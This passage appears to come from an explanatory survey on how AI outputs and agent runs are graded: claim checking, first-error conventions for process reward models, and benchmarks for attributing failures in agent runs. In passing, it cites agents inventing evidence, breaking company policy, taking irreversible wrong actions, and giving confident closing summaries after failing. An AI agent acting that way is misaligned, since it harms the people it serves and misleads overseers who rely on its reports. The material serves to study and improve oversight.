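Rehman and Yeh therefore report the share of claims kept and the share of answers with any content alongside the success rate, which exposes empty answers. F1@K also penalises empty answers, but it doesn't show which facts are missing. A report on two suppliers could reach K with facts about their histories and never give a price. The completeness measure in DecMetrics wouldn't detect the missing price either, because it only checks whether the splitter missed anything in the report.

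If a rubric lists the facts a report should contain, the grader can check the claims in the report and also check whether the report covers each item in the rubric. The second check is only as good as the rubric, which for agent runs must also include actions the agent should have taken.

### Claims that mislead together

A grader that checks claims separately can miss a misleading comparison. For example, a report could state that supplier A charges €48 a unit and supplier B charges $54. Both claims are true, so the grader will pass both, but a reader who sees 48 next to 54 may conclude that A is cheaper. At $1.16 to the euro, A's price is $55.68 before delivery.

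Splitting can also remove the words that connect two facts. "Sales fell because the company changed suppliers" contains two events and a causal link between them. If the splitter keeps only the events, the grader may confirm both without checking whether one caused the other. Magomere and colleagues address this by making the splitter list such relations first. Listing a relation helps only if it then appears in a claim, either on its own or as part of another claim.

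*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where it can. It maps the connections between the people, things and dates in a sentence. If the map is small and connected, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise, the verifier checks each connection with the full sentence in view, then combines the doubtful parts into longer claims and searches again. Wang and colleagues report better average results across five underlying models than the earlier methods they compared.

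This preserves meaning within a sentence, but a misleading impression like the one from the two prices can arise across two sentences, or two pages, and checking each sentence in full won't catch it. The grader would have to work out what a reasonable reader would conclude from the passage and check that conclusion as a further claim. For the supplier report, that claim would be "A is cheaper than B", and it would fail the check.

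### Claims that depend on each other

In the supplier report, the claim that A is $4,000 cheaper is an inherited error, so counting both it and A's wrong total penalizes the report twice for one mistake. FActScore's annotators could mark such claims as "irrelevant", a label that also covered material unrelated to the request. Marking a claim irrelevant doesn't remove the penalty, because the claim stays in the total and gets no credit. Leaving out all irrelevant claims would have raised ChatGPT's score from 58% to about 65%, and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to about 49%.

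*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* also links each flagged claim to the earlier false claim that caused it. With those links, a grader can report the first error and the claims that inherited it, and the overseer can decide how heavily to penalize each. The links themselves need to be verified, and the auditors checked them along with the splitting.

Dependence between claims can also hide an error. Suppose a report says that both suppliers can meet the deadline, that B costs less, and that B therefore has the more reliable factory. If the company finds evidence for each claim separately, all three pass, even though a lower price isn't evidence of reliability. Keeping the word "therefore" in the third claim gives the verifier a chance to notice the bad inference, but it then has to judge whether one statement follows from another, which it can't settle by searching.

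## Finding the first error in a chain of reasoning

Most steps in a proof or calculation build on earlier ones, so after one wrong step, it is no longer obvious how to label the later steps.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. The later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value, so people can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are correct. Steps 5, 6, 7 and 10 of the ten-step supplier run contain inherited errors and are hard to grade for the same reason.

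### Three conventions

Graders deal with these steps in three ways, which give the supplier run very different scores.

| Convention | Steps that earn credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only up to the first error | 1, 2, 3 | 3/10 |
| Count everything that depends on an error as wrong | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 4/10 |
| Carry errors forward | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 8/10 |

Pass/fail grading, as before, gives the run 0.

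Judging only up to the first error takes the least effort of these conventions, since the grader only has to find that error and can ignore any ambiguous steps after it. Work scores higher the later its first error comes, so the order of the steps affects the score. If the agent had checked delivery times before reading A's prices, the same work would have scored 4/10. The wrong contract date in step 9 doesn't affect the score. This convention suits someone who wants to know where to restart the work, or who needs many labels with little effort.

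Counting dependent steps as wrong rewards conclusions that a reader can use, so it makes sense for proofs and any other work whose intermediate results somebody will rely on. Step 8 keeps its credit because delivery times don't depend on prices, but the grader has to trace the dependencies to know that. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a blunter rule and labels every step after the first significant error incorrect, so the run would lose its credit for step 8. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) does the same, though it notes that a later step need not depend on everything before it. Under either rule, one mistake lowers the score more if the agent spells out its consequences in more steps. Merging steps 5 and 6 would raise the supplier run's score from 4/10 to 4/9.

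Carrying errors forward rewards sound reasoning and penalizes each separate mistake once. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks the steps of biology protocols, has a similar rule that an early error doesn't automatically make the later steps wrong, and that several steps can each have their own error. This is the best convention for judging skill or estimating how many corrections the work needs (two for the supplier run). It is a poor guide to whether the result is usable, so an overseer who carries errors forward should grade the final result separately.

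### PRM800K

Much of the research on step-by-step grading uses the first convention, partly because of PRM800K, a dataset from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of an output and not only its result. Their dataset has about 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. People labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

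The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong final answers but scored highly with their latest reward model, because obvious mistakes would have done little to improve the model. Only 14% of the solutions reached the correct final answer, yet 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

In the main phase of the work, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative, because Lightman and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with a reward model trained on final answers. For a correct solution, both kinds of training data show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, labels that stop at the first error add only its location. Labels for later steps would have given the process reward model a further advantage. Stopping also limited the labellers' work, since without an answer key, anyone checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

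To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied the model's probabilities that each step was correct. A solution whose three steps get 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 scores 0.38. One doubtful step lowers the score sharply, but longer solutions also tend to score lower. They also tried using the lowest step score, but multiplying the probabilities and counting neutral steps as positive worked best.

On recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution from 100 per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. These models are now very old, but the comparison was strong evidence for step labels at the time.

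The quality of the labels is harder to judge. Labellers had to match the researchers on at least 75% of the screening questions. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from this that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. That seems too pessimistic, because 75% was the minimum to qualify, and the researchers later removed labellers whose work got worse.

A more basic objection is that models now often go back and correct themselves, and labels that stop at the first error can't record this. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore estimate two probabilities for each step: b, that it breaks reasoning that was valid until then, and r, that it repairs an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error, each step updates it as follows:

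new p = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

Suppose p is 0.1 after the supplier agent misreads the euros. The agent then reopens the quotation and converts the prices. If b is 0 and r is 0.8 for that step, p rises to 0.82. Gan and colleagues report that their model guided a search through partial solutions 5.6% better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established process reward model.

### Labels from sampled continuations

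Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to derive step labels from answer keys. Pisano and Navigli describe the method behind Math-Shepherd, a 2024 dataset. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, a language model finishes it several times, and the step's score is the share of those attempts that reach the known answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations per step. They tried a "soft" label, which is the share of continuations that succeed, and a "hard" label, which counts the step as correct if at least one succeeds.

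Both labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is valid. If continuations from a wrong step reach the right answer 20% of the time, at least one of eight will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83, so the wrong step will usually get a hard label of "correct". If only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed because the problem is hard, all eight will fail with probability 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66, so the correct step will usually get a hard label of "wrong".

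This problem can be severe when there are few possible answers, as in the supplier run. Suppose that after step 4 the model ignores the prices and picks a supplier at random. More than 99% of the time, at least one of its eight continuations will recommend B, so the misreading of the euros will count as a correct step.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes both kinds of mislabelling and notes that self-correcting models make the problem worse. The method is also slow. Labelling nearly a million steps with eight continuations each took about 23,040 GPU hours.

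*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error with fewer continuations. It samples continuations from the middle of a solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. With eight continuations at each point, a 64-step solution needs about 48 continuations instead of the 512 needed to check every step. But if a continuation reaches the correct answer despite an earlier error, the search moves past that error and never returns to it.

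Pisano and Navigli avoid sampling by using planning puzzles such as Sokoban and the Tower of Hanoi, for which a program can compute the best plan. An impossible move scores 0, a move into a dead end 0.25, one that requires backtracking 0.5, any other legal but suboptimal move 0.75, and an optimal move 1. Adding about a million of these steps to existing training data improved their process reward models in mathematics and elsewhere. The labels are precise, but they too mix validity with the chance of success, since a move into a dead end is legal but scores only 0.25.

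### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test how well a grader locates the first error. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from four sets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to mathematical olympiads (Omni-MATH). The grader must name the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

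E is the share of erroneous solutions for which the grader identifies the exact step where the first error occurs, and C is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A grader that accepts everything scores 0, and one with E = 30% and C = 90% scores 45.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes a grader that accepts a bad solution from one that notices a problem but names the wrong step. F1 gives neither any credit because it requires the exact step, although a warning one step late would be much more useful than none to someone repairing the solution.

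Three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise first annotated each solution, and others joined until three agreed or five had tried.

| Problem set | Right answers with a faulty step | First three annotators agreed, erroneous solutions | First three annotators agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
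| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with correct final answers contained at least one faulty step. Grading by final answer alone would have passed all of those solutions. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date.

Agreement is lower for erroneous solutions partly because the annotators also had to agree on the error's location. Even so, the percentages overstate how readily annotators agree. Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, and the percentages exclude the roughly 30% of all solutions that the team discarded, mostly because no three annotators could agree. Leaving out the most disputed cases also makes the benchmark easier than real grading work.

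Graders sometimes disagree about the first error because they define errors differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas *LeanPRM* (2026) trains its grader to flag the first unjustified step, even if the step is true. As training went on, the grader flagged an error earlier than ProcessBench did in 158, then 236, then 379 solutions. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its grader's shortfall on the benchmark to this difference but did not test the explanation directly. An overseer should settle the definition before comparing graders.

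Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare process reward models trained on different kinds of labels. They also had each model choose the best of eight solutions to each problem from seven other tests.

| Source of step labels | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations (their own data) | 40.1 | 65.9% |
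| AI judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for locating errors, despite being fewer. They gave no advantage for choosing answers, where majority voting beat every model with 66.2%. The differences in the last column are small, but it makes sense that labels that predict success would do better there. The human labels came from different solutions, so the cleanest comparison is between the AI judge's labels and the researchers' own sampled labels, which covered the same solutions. The researchers also tried keeping only the solutions where these two sources agreed on the error's location. This left about 40% of the data, which worked about as well as all of the judge's labels.

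Two methods from 2026 need no step labels. For one of them, described in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on final answers alone, giving the most weight to the point where a solution looks most likely to have gone wrong. Their model reached an F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for the same underlying model trained on sampled continuations. They acknowledge that human labels still work better.

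In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a grader without answer keys. They insert "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps of several solutions at once, measure the probability a language model assigns to each arrangement of marks, and train the grader to choose arrangements with high probability. The grader was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first errors than the same language model judging solutions one at a time.

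Specialised graders still trail general reasoning models on ProcessBench. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 75.8 for the best process reward model in its comparison and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model from 2024.

### Hard2Verify

ProcessBench contains the mistakes of fairly weak models, and mistakes by stronger ones are harder to find. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so a grader can't rely on knowing the answer. Labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or more than 16 minutes per step.

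Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a mistake, derives from an earlier mistake, or relies on a result without enough justification. They based this strict standard on mathematics competitions, where only a completely correct solution gets full marks. By this standard, 780 steps were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

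Graders that did well on ProcessBench often failed on Hard2Verify. On the same measure of finding the first error, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Its two reported averages on Hard2Verify imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located about 1% of the first errors.

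The weaker graders marked nearly every step correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. A human annotator caught the gap, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. High agreement on correct steps is therefore weak evidence that a grader is reliable, and an overseer should test it on solutions with known errors.

GPT-5 did best, scoring 89.5 at deciding whether a whole solution was correct, 85.8 at labelling individual steps, and 69.7 at naming the first error. The strict convention helps explain the gap between the last two scores. If an error starts at step 4 and the grader first flags it at step 5, it can still label nearly all the steps correctly, but it gets no credit for the first error.

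Asking the grader for a verdict on every step, then taking the first step marked "incorrect" as the first error, raised GPT-5's first-error score to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. It lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6, so both prompts are worth trying on a new grader.

Top scores on the benchmark have improved only modestly since then. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 with the original step-labelling prompt, and it scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5. With their own prompt, which also asks for the severity of each fault, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Of the steps Opus flagged, 82% were actually wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are not the limit of what AI graders can do.

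Combining cheaper graders helped more. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b list faults separately, then either a judge checks and merges the lists or the copies debate until they agree. This method beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of running Opus. Pandit and colleagues had found that majority voting among up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model barely helped, while letting a model think longer did. Majority voting probably helped less because it discards a fault that only one grader noticed, whereas the newer method can examine that fault and keep it.

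*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tries to make errors easier to find by rewriting a proof as separate modules and checking each one. On Hard2Verify, this method and its baseline found every error in about the same share of proofs.

A grader can also reject a proof for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but the figure falls to 55.1% when counting only rejections that located and explained the error as the experts did. Knowing what is wrong helps a model correct a solution. Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 competition problems after their jury found faults in the solutions. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

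### Where an error begins and where it shows

A grader that reads from the beginning and stops at the first step that looks wrong may stop too late, because an early mistake can look plausible until a later step exposes its consequences. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written answer about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells sensibly, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A checker that only read forward marked step 5 as the first error. If only the steps before the first error earn credit, the answer would get credit for four steps instead of one.

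The PRO method checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step gives a valid basis for the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits it and the next step into smaller steps and repeats the checks. The error shows at the earliest step that still fails.

PRO then looks for the step where the error began. A language model proposes up to five steps where the error might have started, and the step where it shows stays on the list. For each candidate, the model rewrites the step and repeats the two checks. If the rewrite removes the inconsistency, that is evidence that the error began there. Finally, PRO compares the candidates, using the order of the steps and the results of the rewrites, and chooses one. In the diabetes example, it correctly chose step 2.

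The researchers compared PRO with GoV, which only checks forward, using four language models. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO's rate of finding the first error was 0 to 5.8 percentage points higher than GoV's. On 450 medical answers, half of them with planted errors, the gain was 8.4 to 14.7 points. In a test on sums arranged in a triangle, PRO scored slightly lower than GoV on the smallest triangles (98.4% against 99.4%) but much higher on the largest (56.5% against 46.6%). This supports the explanation that looking back helps more when an error can spread through more steps.

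The gain in medicine came with more false alarms. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 40.0% of errors, compared with 27.6% for GoV, but it accepted only 71.1% of correct answers, compared with 81.8%. Half of the test answers were correct. If nine in ten were, as they might be with a good medical model, PRO would give the right verdict on about 68% of answers and GoV on about 76%. Tracing errors back is therefore most useful once an answer is already known to be wrong.

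Later steps can also show that an earlier step was not a mistake. A model may explore an idea that looks wrong and then make good use of it. In a test reported in *GPRM*, a grader that could not see later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases. When the grader could see them, the rate fell to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising exploratory steps that proved useful. A finished proof or report already contains the later steps, so a grader should read to the end before deciding where the first error is.

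## Finding the errors in an agent's run

An agent acts as well as reasons, which changes what a grader should count as an error. An agent may be unable to undo a wrong action, such as refunding the wrong customer or deleting a file, whereas a mathematician can cross out a wrong line. Agents also have to explore, so opening a promising link and finding the page gone isn't a mistake. An agent may notice its own error and repair it ten steps later. A run can also fail because of something the agent didn't do, even if every recorded step is fine.

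Agents often repair their own errors. In a pilot study for *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, between seven and eight per run. Earlier annotators had blamed one error in each run for the failure. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% stayed in the run but did no harm. For example, one agent miscounted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count. A grader who stops at the first error, as many do with proofs, will often stop at one that the agent later fixed.

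Experiments can partly settle whether an agent could still have recovered from an error. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) describes a test in which a teacher model finishes the task several times from just after the error and several times with the error rolled back. The error is recoverable if at least half of the runs from just after it succeed. It is irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of those runs succeed and at least half of the rolled-back runs do. Any other result is ambiguous. The result depends on which model continues the run, since a strong model may recover from an error that the original agent could not.

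### Labelling every step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool calls in it. The runs came from five models that each attempted 200 tasks, drawn equally from four older benchmarks. The tasks covered questions about Wikipedia articles, web research, software tool use, and customer service.

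| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | Reads a tool's output correctly; finds and fixes an earlier error |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little or unclear effect | Follows a valid link to a missing page; restates a plan |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | Invents evidence; breaks a company policy; repeats a failed action without changing anything |

PRM800K also had a neutral label, but in an agent's run the label is also used to avoid penalizing exploratory steps, because an agent often can't know what a search will return until it tries.

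Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or turns to a subtask that doesn't depend on it. This is close to the convention that counts dependent steps as wrong. In the supplier run, steps 1, 2, 3 and 8 get +1, and steps 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 get −1. Step 9, which gives the wrong contract date, can get 0 because the instructions allow a 0 for a false statement that no later step relies on. If the agent had reopened the quotations after step 7 and converted the euros, that correction would have got +1, and so would a correct recommendation after it.

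Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. That is good agreement for such varied material, but the experts could see official solutions and labels from three AI models, which may have drawn their answers together. To check, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the AI labels, and this group matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The researchers conclude that the AI labels mainly made the work easier, though the lower figure is also consistent with some influence on the experts' answers. The rule about spreading errors probably raised agreement too, because two people who agree on where an error starts and what depends on it will agree on many of the steps that follow.

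The best of 20 AI graders, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs. The second figure overstates how well it finds errors, because a grader also gets credit for correctly reporting that a run has no error. On the longest quarter of the runs, the accuracy of the models tested fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for steps and by 11 to 22 points for first errors. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

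The two graders that Fan and colleagues examined most closely gave +1 too readily and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Often a grader can tell whether a search was useful only by seeing whether the agent later uses the result. But under the instructions, graders must judge each step only by what the agent knew at the time. A human grader can resolve this conflict by using later steps to judge whether an action helped, but not whether it was sensible to try.

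### Why weaker agents can have more correct steps

Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, but it had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before its errors could spread.

Suppose two agents each take three good steps and make a fatal mistake on the fourth. One stops there, so 75% of its steps are correct. The other builds on the mistake for eight more steps, and its share falls to 25%. Both failed, and the second may have come closer to noticing its mistake. Anyone who compares agents by their share of correct steps should also report how many tasks each agent completed.

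The share of correct steps only loosely indicates whether a run succeeded. Depending on the source of the tasks, 26% to 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong.

Letting errors spread seems to help a capable grader choose between runs. Fan and colleagues had AI graders pick the best of eight attempts at web research tasks, with and without the rule that errors spread. Dropping the rule lowered the success rate from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini. With DeepSeek's ordinary mode, dropping it raised the rate from 49.1% to 52.8%. The percentages all fit a test of 53 questions, so the changes amount to seven, three and two questions.

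### The decisive error

A list of wrong steps doesn't show which of them made the run fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, propose a test that replaces one mistaken action in a failed run with a correct one, leaves everything before it unchanged, and lets the rest of the run adjust. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was a decisive error. When several mistakes pass the test, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

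In the supplier run, correcting step 4 would lead the agent to recommend B. Replacing only the recommendation in step 10 would also produce the right answer, so the test alone can't distinguish the cause of the error from its final consequence. Under the rule about the earliest mistake, the cause is step 4.

The test depends heavily on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct too. Taken literally, this would make almost any early slip decisive, because an agent that makes no further mistakes will usually succeed. But if the agent's other mistakes stay in place, some failures have no decisive error. Suppose that in step 3 the agent had also recorded B's total as $64,000 instead of $54,000. Correcting only that total would leave A looking cheaper, at $50,000 against $54,000. Correcting only the currency would also leave A looking cheaper,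 at $58,000 against $64,000, so the agent would recommend A either way.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, drop the test partly because errors can combine like this. They also point out that annotators rarely have a perfect replacement action and can't regenerate the rest of the run. They instead mark every step that was wrong given what came before, that the agent never corrected, and that contributed to the failure. This catches both mistakes in the example. The drawback is that deciding whether a step "contributed" leaves more to the annotator's judgement than checking for a change in the outcome would.

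### How well people and models find it

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Of the failures, 126 are runs of at most ten steps by automatically assembled teams, and the other 58 are runs of up to 130 steps by a hand-built system. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion. They judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the agents.

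The original paper's best method for finding the step with the error used GPT-4o to read the run one step at a time. It identified the right step 14.2% of the time, averaged over short and long runs and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would have averaged 11.6%.

Results have since improved greatly. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have a model map which steps used other steps' output, then trace the failure backwards through the map. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models directly which step caused the failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) present SOAP, a method that scores each step from a small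 model's internal activity.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the correct answer (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Influence graph with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The figures for long runs come from too few answers to support a ranking. The 39.3% fits 11 correct answers out of 28, and the 29.3% is 17 out of 58. On short runs, the map clearly helped Opus 5, which found 46.4% of the steps when it read the raw record instead. Its answer was within three steps of the right one 84% of the time, but this is a loose test, because the window can cover seven steps of a ten-step run.

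Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain why the step that caused a failure is easy to miss. In one run from Who&When, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover were much more obviously wrong than the click. A grader that scores steps separately will tend to pick one of those attempts as the error, so SOAP passes part of the suspicion on each later step back to the earlier steps which that step drew on.

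A model's internal activity may also contain more information about an error than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. But they trained the classifier on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned some of the annotators' habits as well as real signs of error.

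Errors in the labels could explain some of the graders' failures. Qi and colleagues' TrajErrBench helps to separate label errors from grader errors because three people labelled every run independently. It contains 400 failed customer-service runs, averaging 29 steps, and 86 failed coding runs, averaging 120 steps.

| | Customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.91 | 0.67 |
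| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked directly | 42.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, using TrajDebug | 52.8% | 24.4% |

Annotators agreed almost perfectly about the customer-service runs, yet the best AI graders found the right step only about half the time, so ambiguous labels can't explain much of that gap. They may explain more of it on the coding runs, where even the annotators often disagreed. The TrajDebug method requires a quotation for each suspected error and another for whatever the error contradicts, then sets aside errors that the agent repaired without much extra work.

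Qi and colleagues also gave the diagnoses to an agent and had it retry the tasks it had failed. Its average success rate across three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. A plain request to find the critical error and write feedback raised it to 87.3%, so a better diagnosis added little. Some of the gain may come from the second try itself, but they didn't test that effect separately.

### Always naming the last step

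A grader can score well on some of these benchmarks without reading the runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step as the error. It was right on 96% of 110 failed runs by a retail customer-service agent, and on 88% and 67% of the runs in two airline sets. On all three sets, it beat every other method they tried, including GPT-4o as a judge.

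This happens because of how the sets' labels treat omissions. In most of these failures, the agent stopped and handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Naagarajan and Streif call a step decisive only if it makes the goal impossible to reach, and an omission has no such step. The labels therefore mark the point where the agent gave up, which is necessarily at or near the end of the run. When the researchers replayed 596 failures against the customer database, only 66 (11%) had a step after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

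Much of the AI judges' apparent failure came from a different interpretation of the word "decisive". Judges tended to pick an early cause, while the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers explained this convention to one judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

The two definitions of "decisive" also give different answers for the supplier run. Step 4 is decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition but not by Naagarajan and Streif's, because the agent could have reread the quotations at any time before it replied. The goal becomes unreachable only at step 10, and only if the company acts on the advice. The first definition is suited to fixing the agent's reasoning, and the second to deciding where to place a safeguard. Benchmark developers should state which definition they used for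 their labels.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best simple position rule (always naming the first, middle or last step). They also want benchmarks to publish the share of failures in which replay confirms a decisive step. Both would take little effort and prevent much confusion. On the long runs in Who&When, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time, which beats GPT-4o's 8.8% when it read one step at a time. On the short runs, always naming the first step is right about 16% of the time. The 2026 results in the table are well above both position rules, so guessing by position doesn't explain them.

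Position can reveal the answer in other kinds of audit too. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that look for unnecessary permissions in an agent's settings before it runs. In one of its six data sources, the needed permission always came first in the list, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

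If the agent's environment can be restored, a grader can test a proposed correction by running it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with 62 failures in a simulated online shop. An AI model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtracted its success rate from the replacement's. They needed the placebo because replaying the agent's own action from a random step led to success 28% of the time.

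The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, though none of the differences among the 13 models was statistically reliable. Position helped much less here. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol always choose the last step, its gain fell from 45 points to 28.

A failed run can sometimes be repaired at more than one step. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two other models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order. It then succeeded in three out of five attempts, compared with none for the placebo. A benchmark with a single correct answer would have marked one of these groups of models wrong. Some newer benchmarks accept more than one answer. *DeFA* (2026)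 notes that certain runs in Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, have several acceptable answers.

Agreeing with other graders also didn't guarantee that a model was useful. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often, choosing the same step as most other models on 87% of the failures, but it ranked eighth in repairing those failures.

Replay has its own limits. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated reliably. They also allowed only one replacement action, so failures with several independent causes may look impossible to repair. Few real environments can be restored exactly. A grader that can diagnose a failure afterwards may also not be able to prevent it. When GPT-6.1 Sol watched the same runs live and could replace one irreversible action before it happened, its gain was 31 points instead of 45. It often stepped in too early and told the agent to read something, which left the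 agent free to make the same mistake later.

### Labelling a run by hand

The following procedure combines the most useful parts of these methods.

1. Before opening the run, write down what a successful result must contain, which actions it requires and which it forbids. For the supplier task, the list would include comparing full costs in one currency and checking both delivery times.
2. Check the actual result, such as the files, the database or the messages sent. An agent's closing summary can sound equally confident after a success and a failure.
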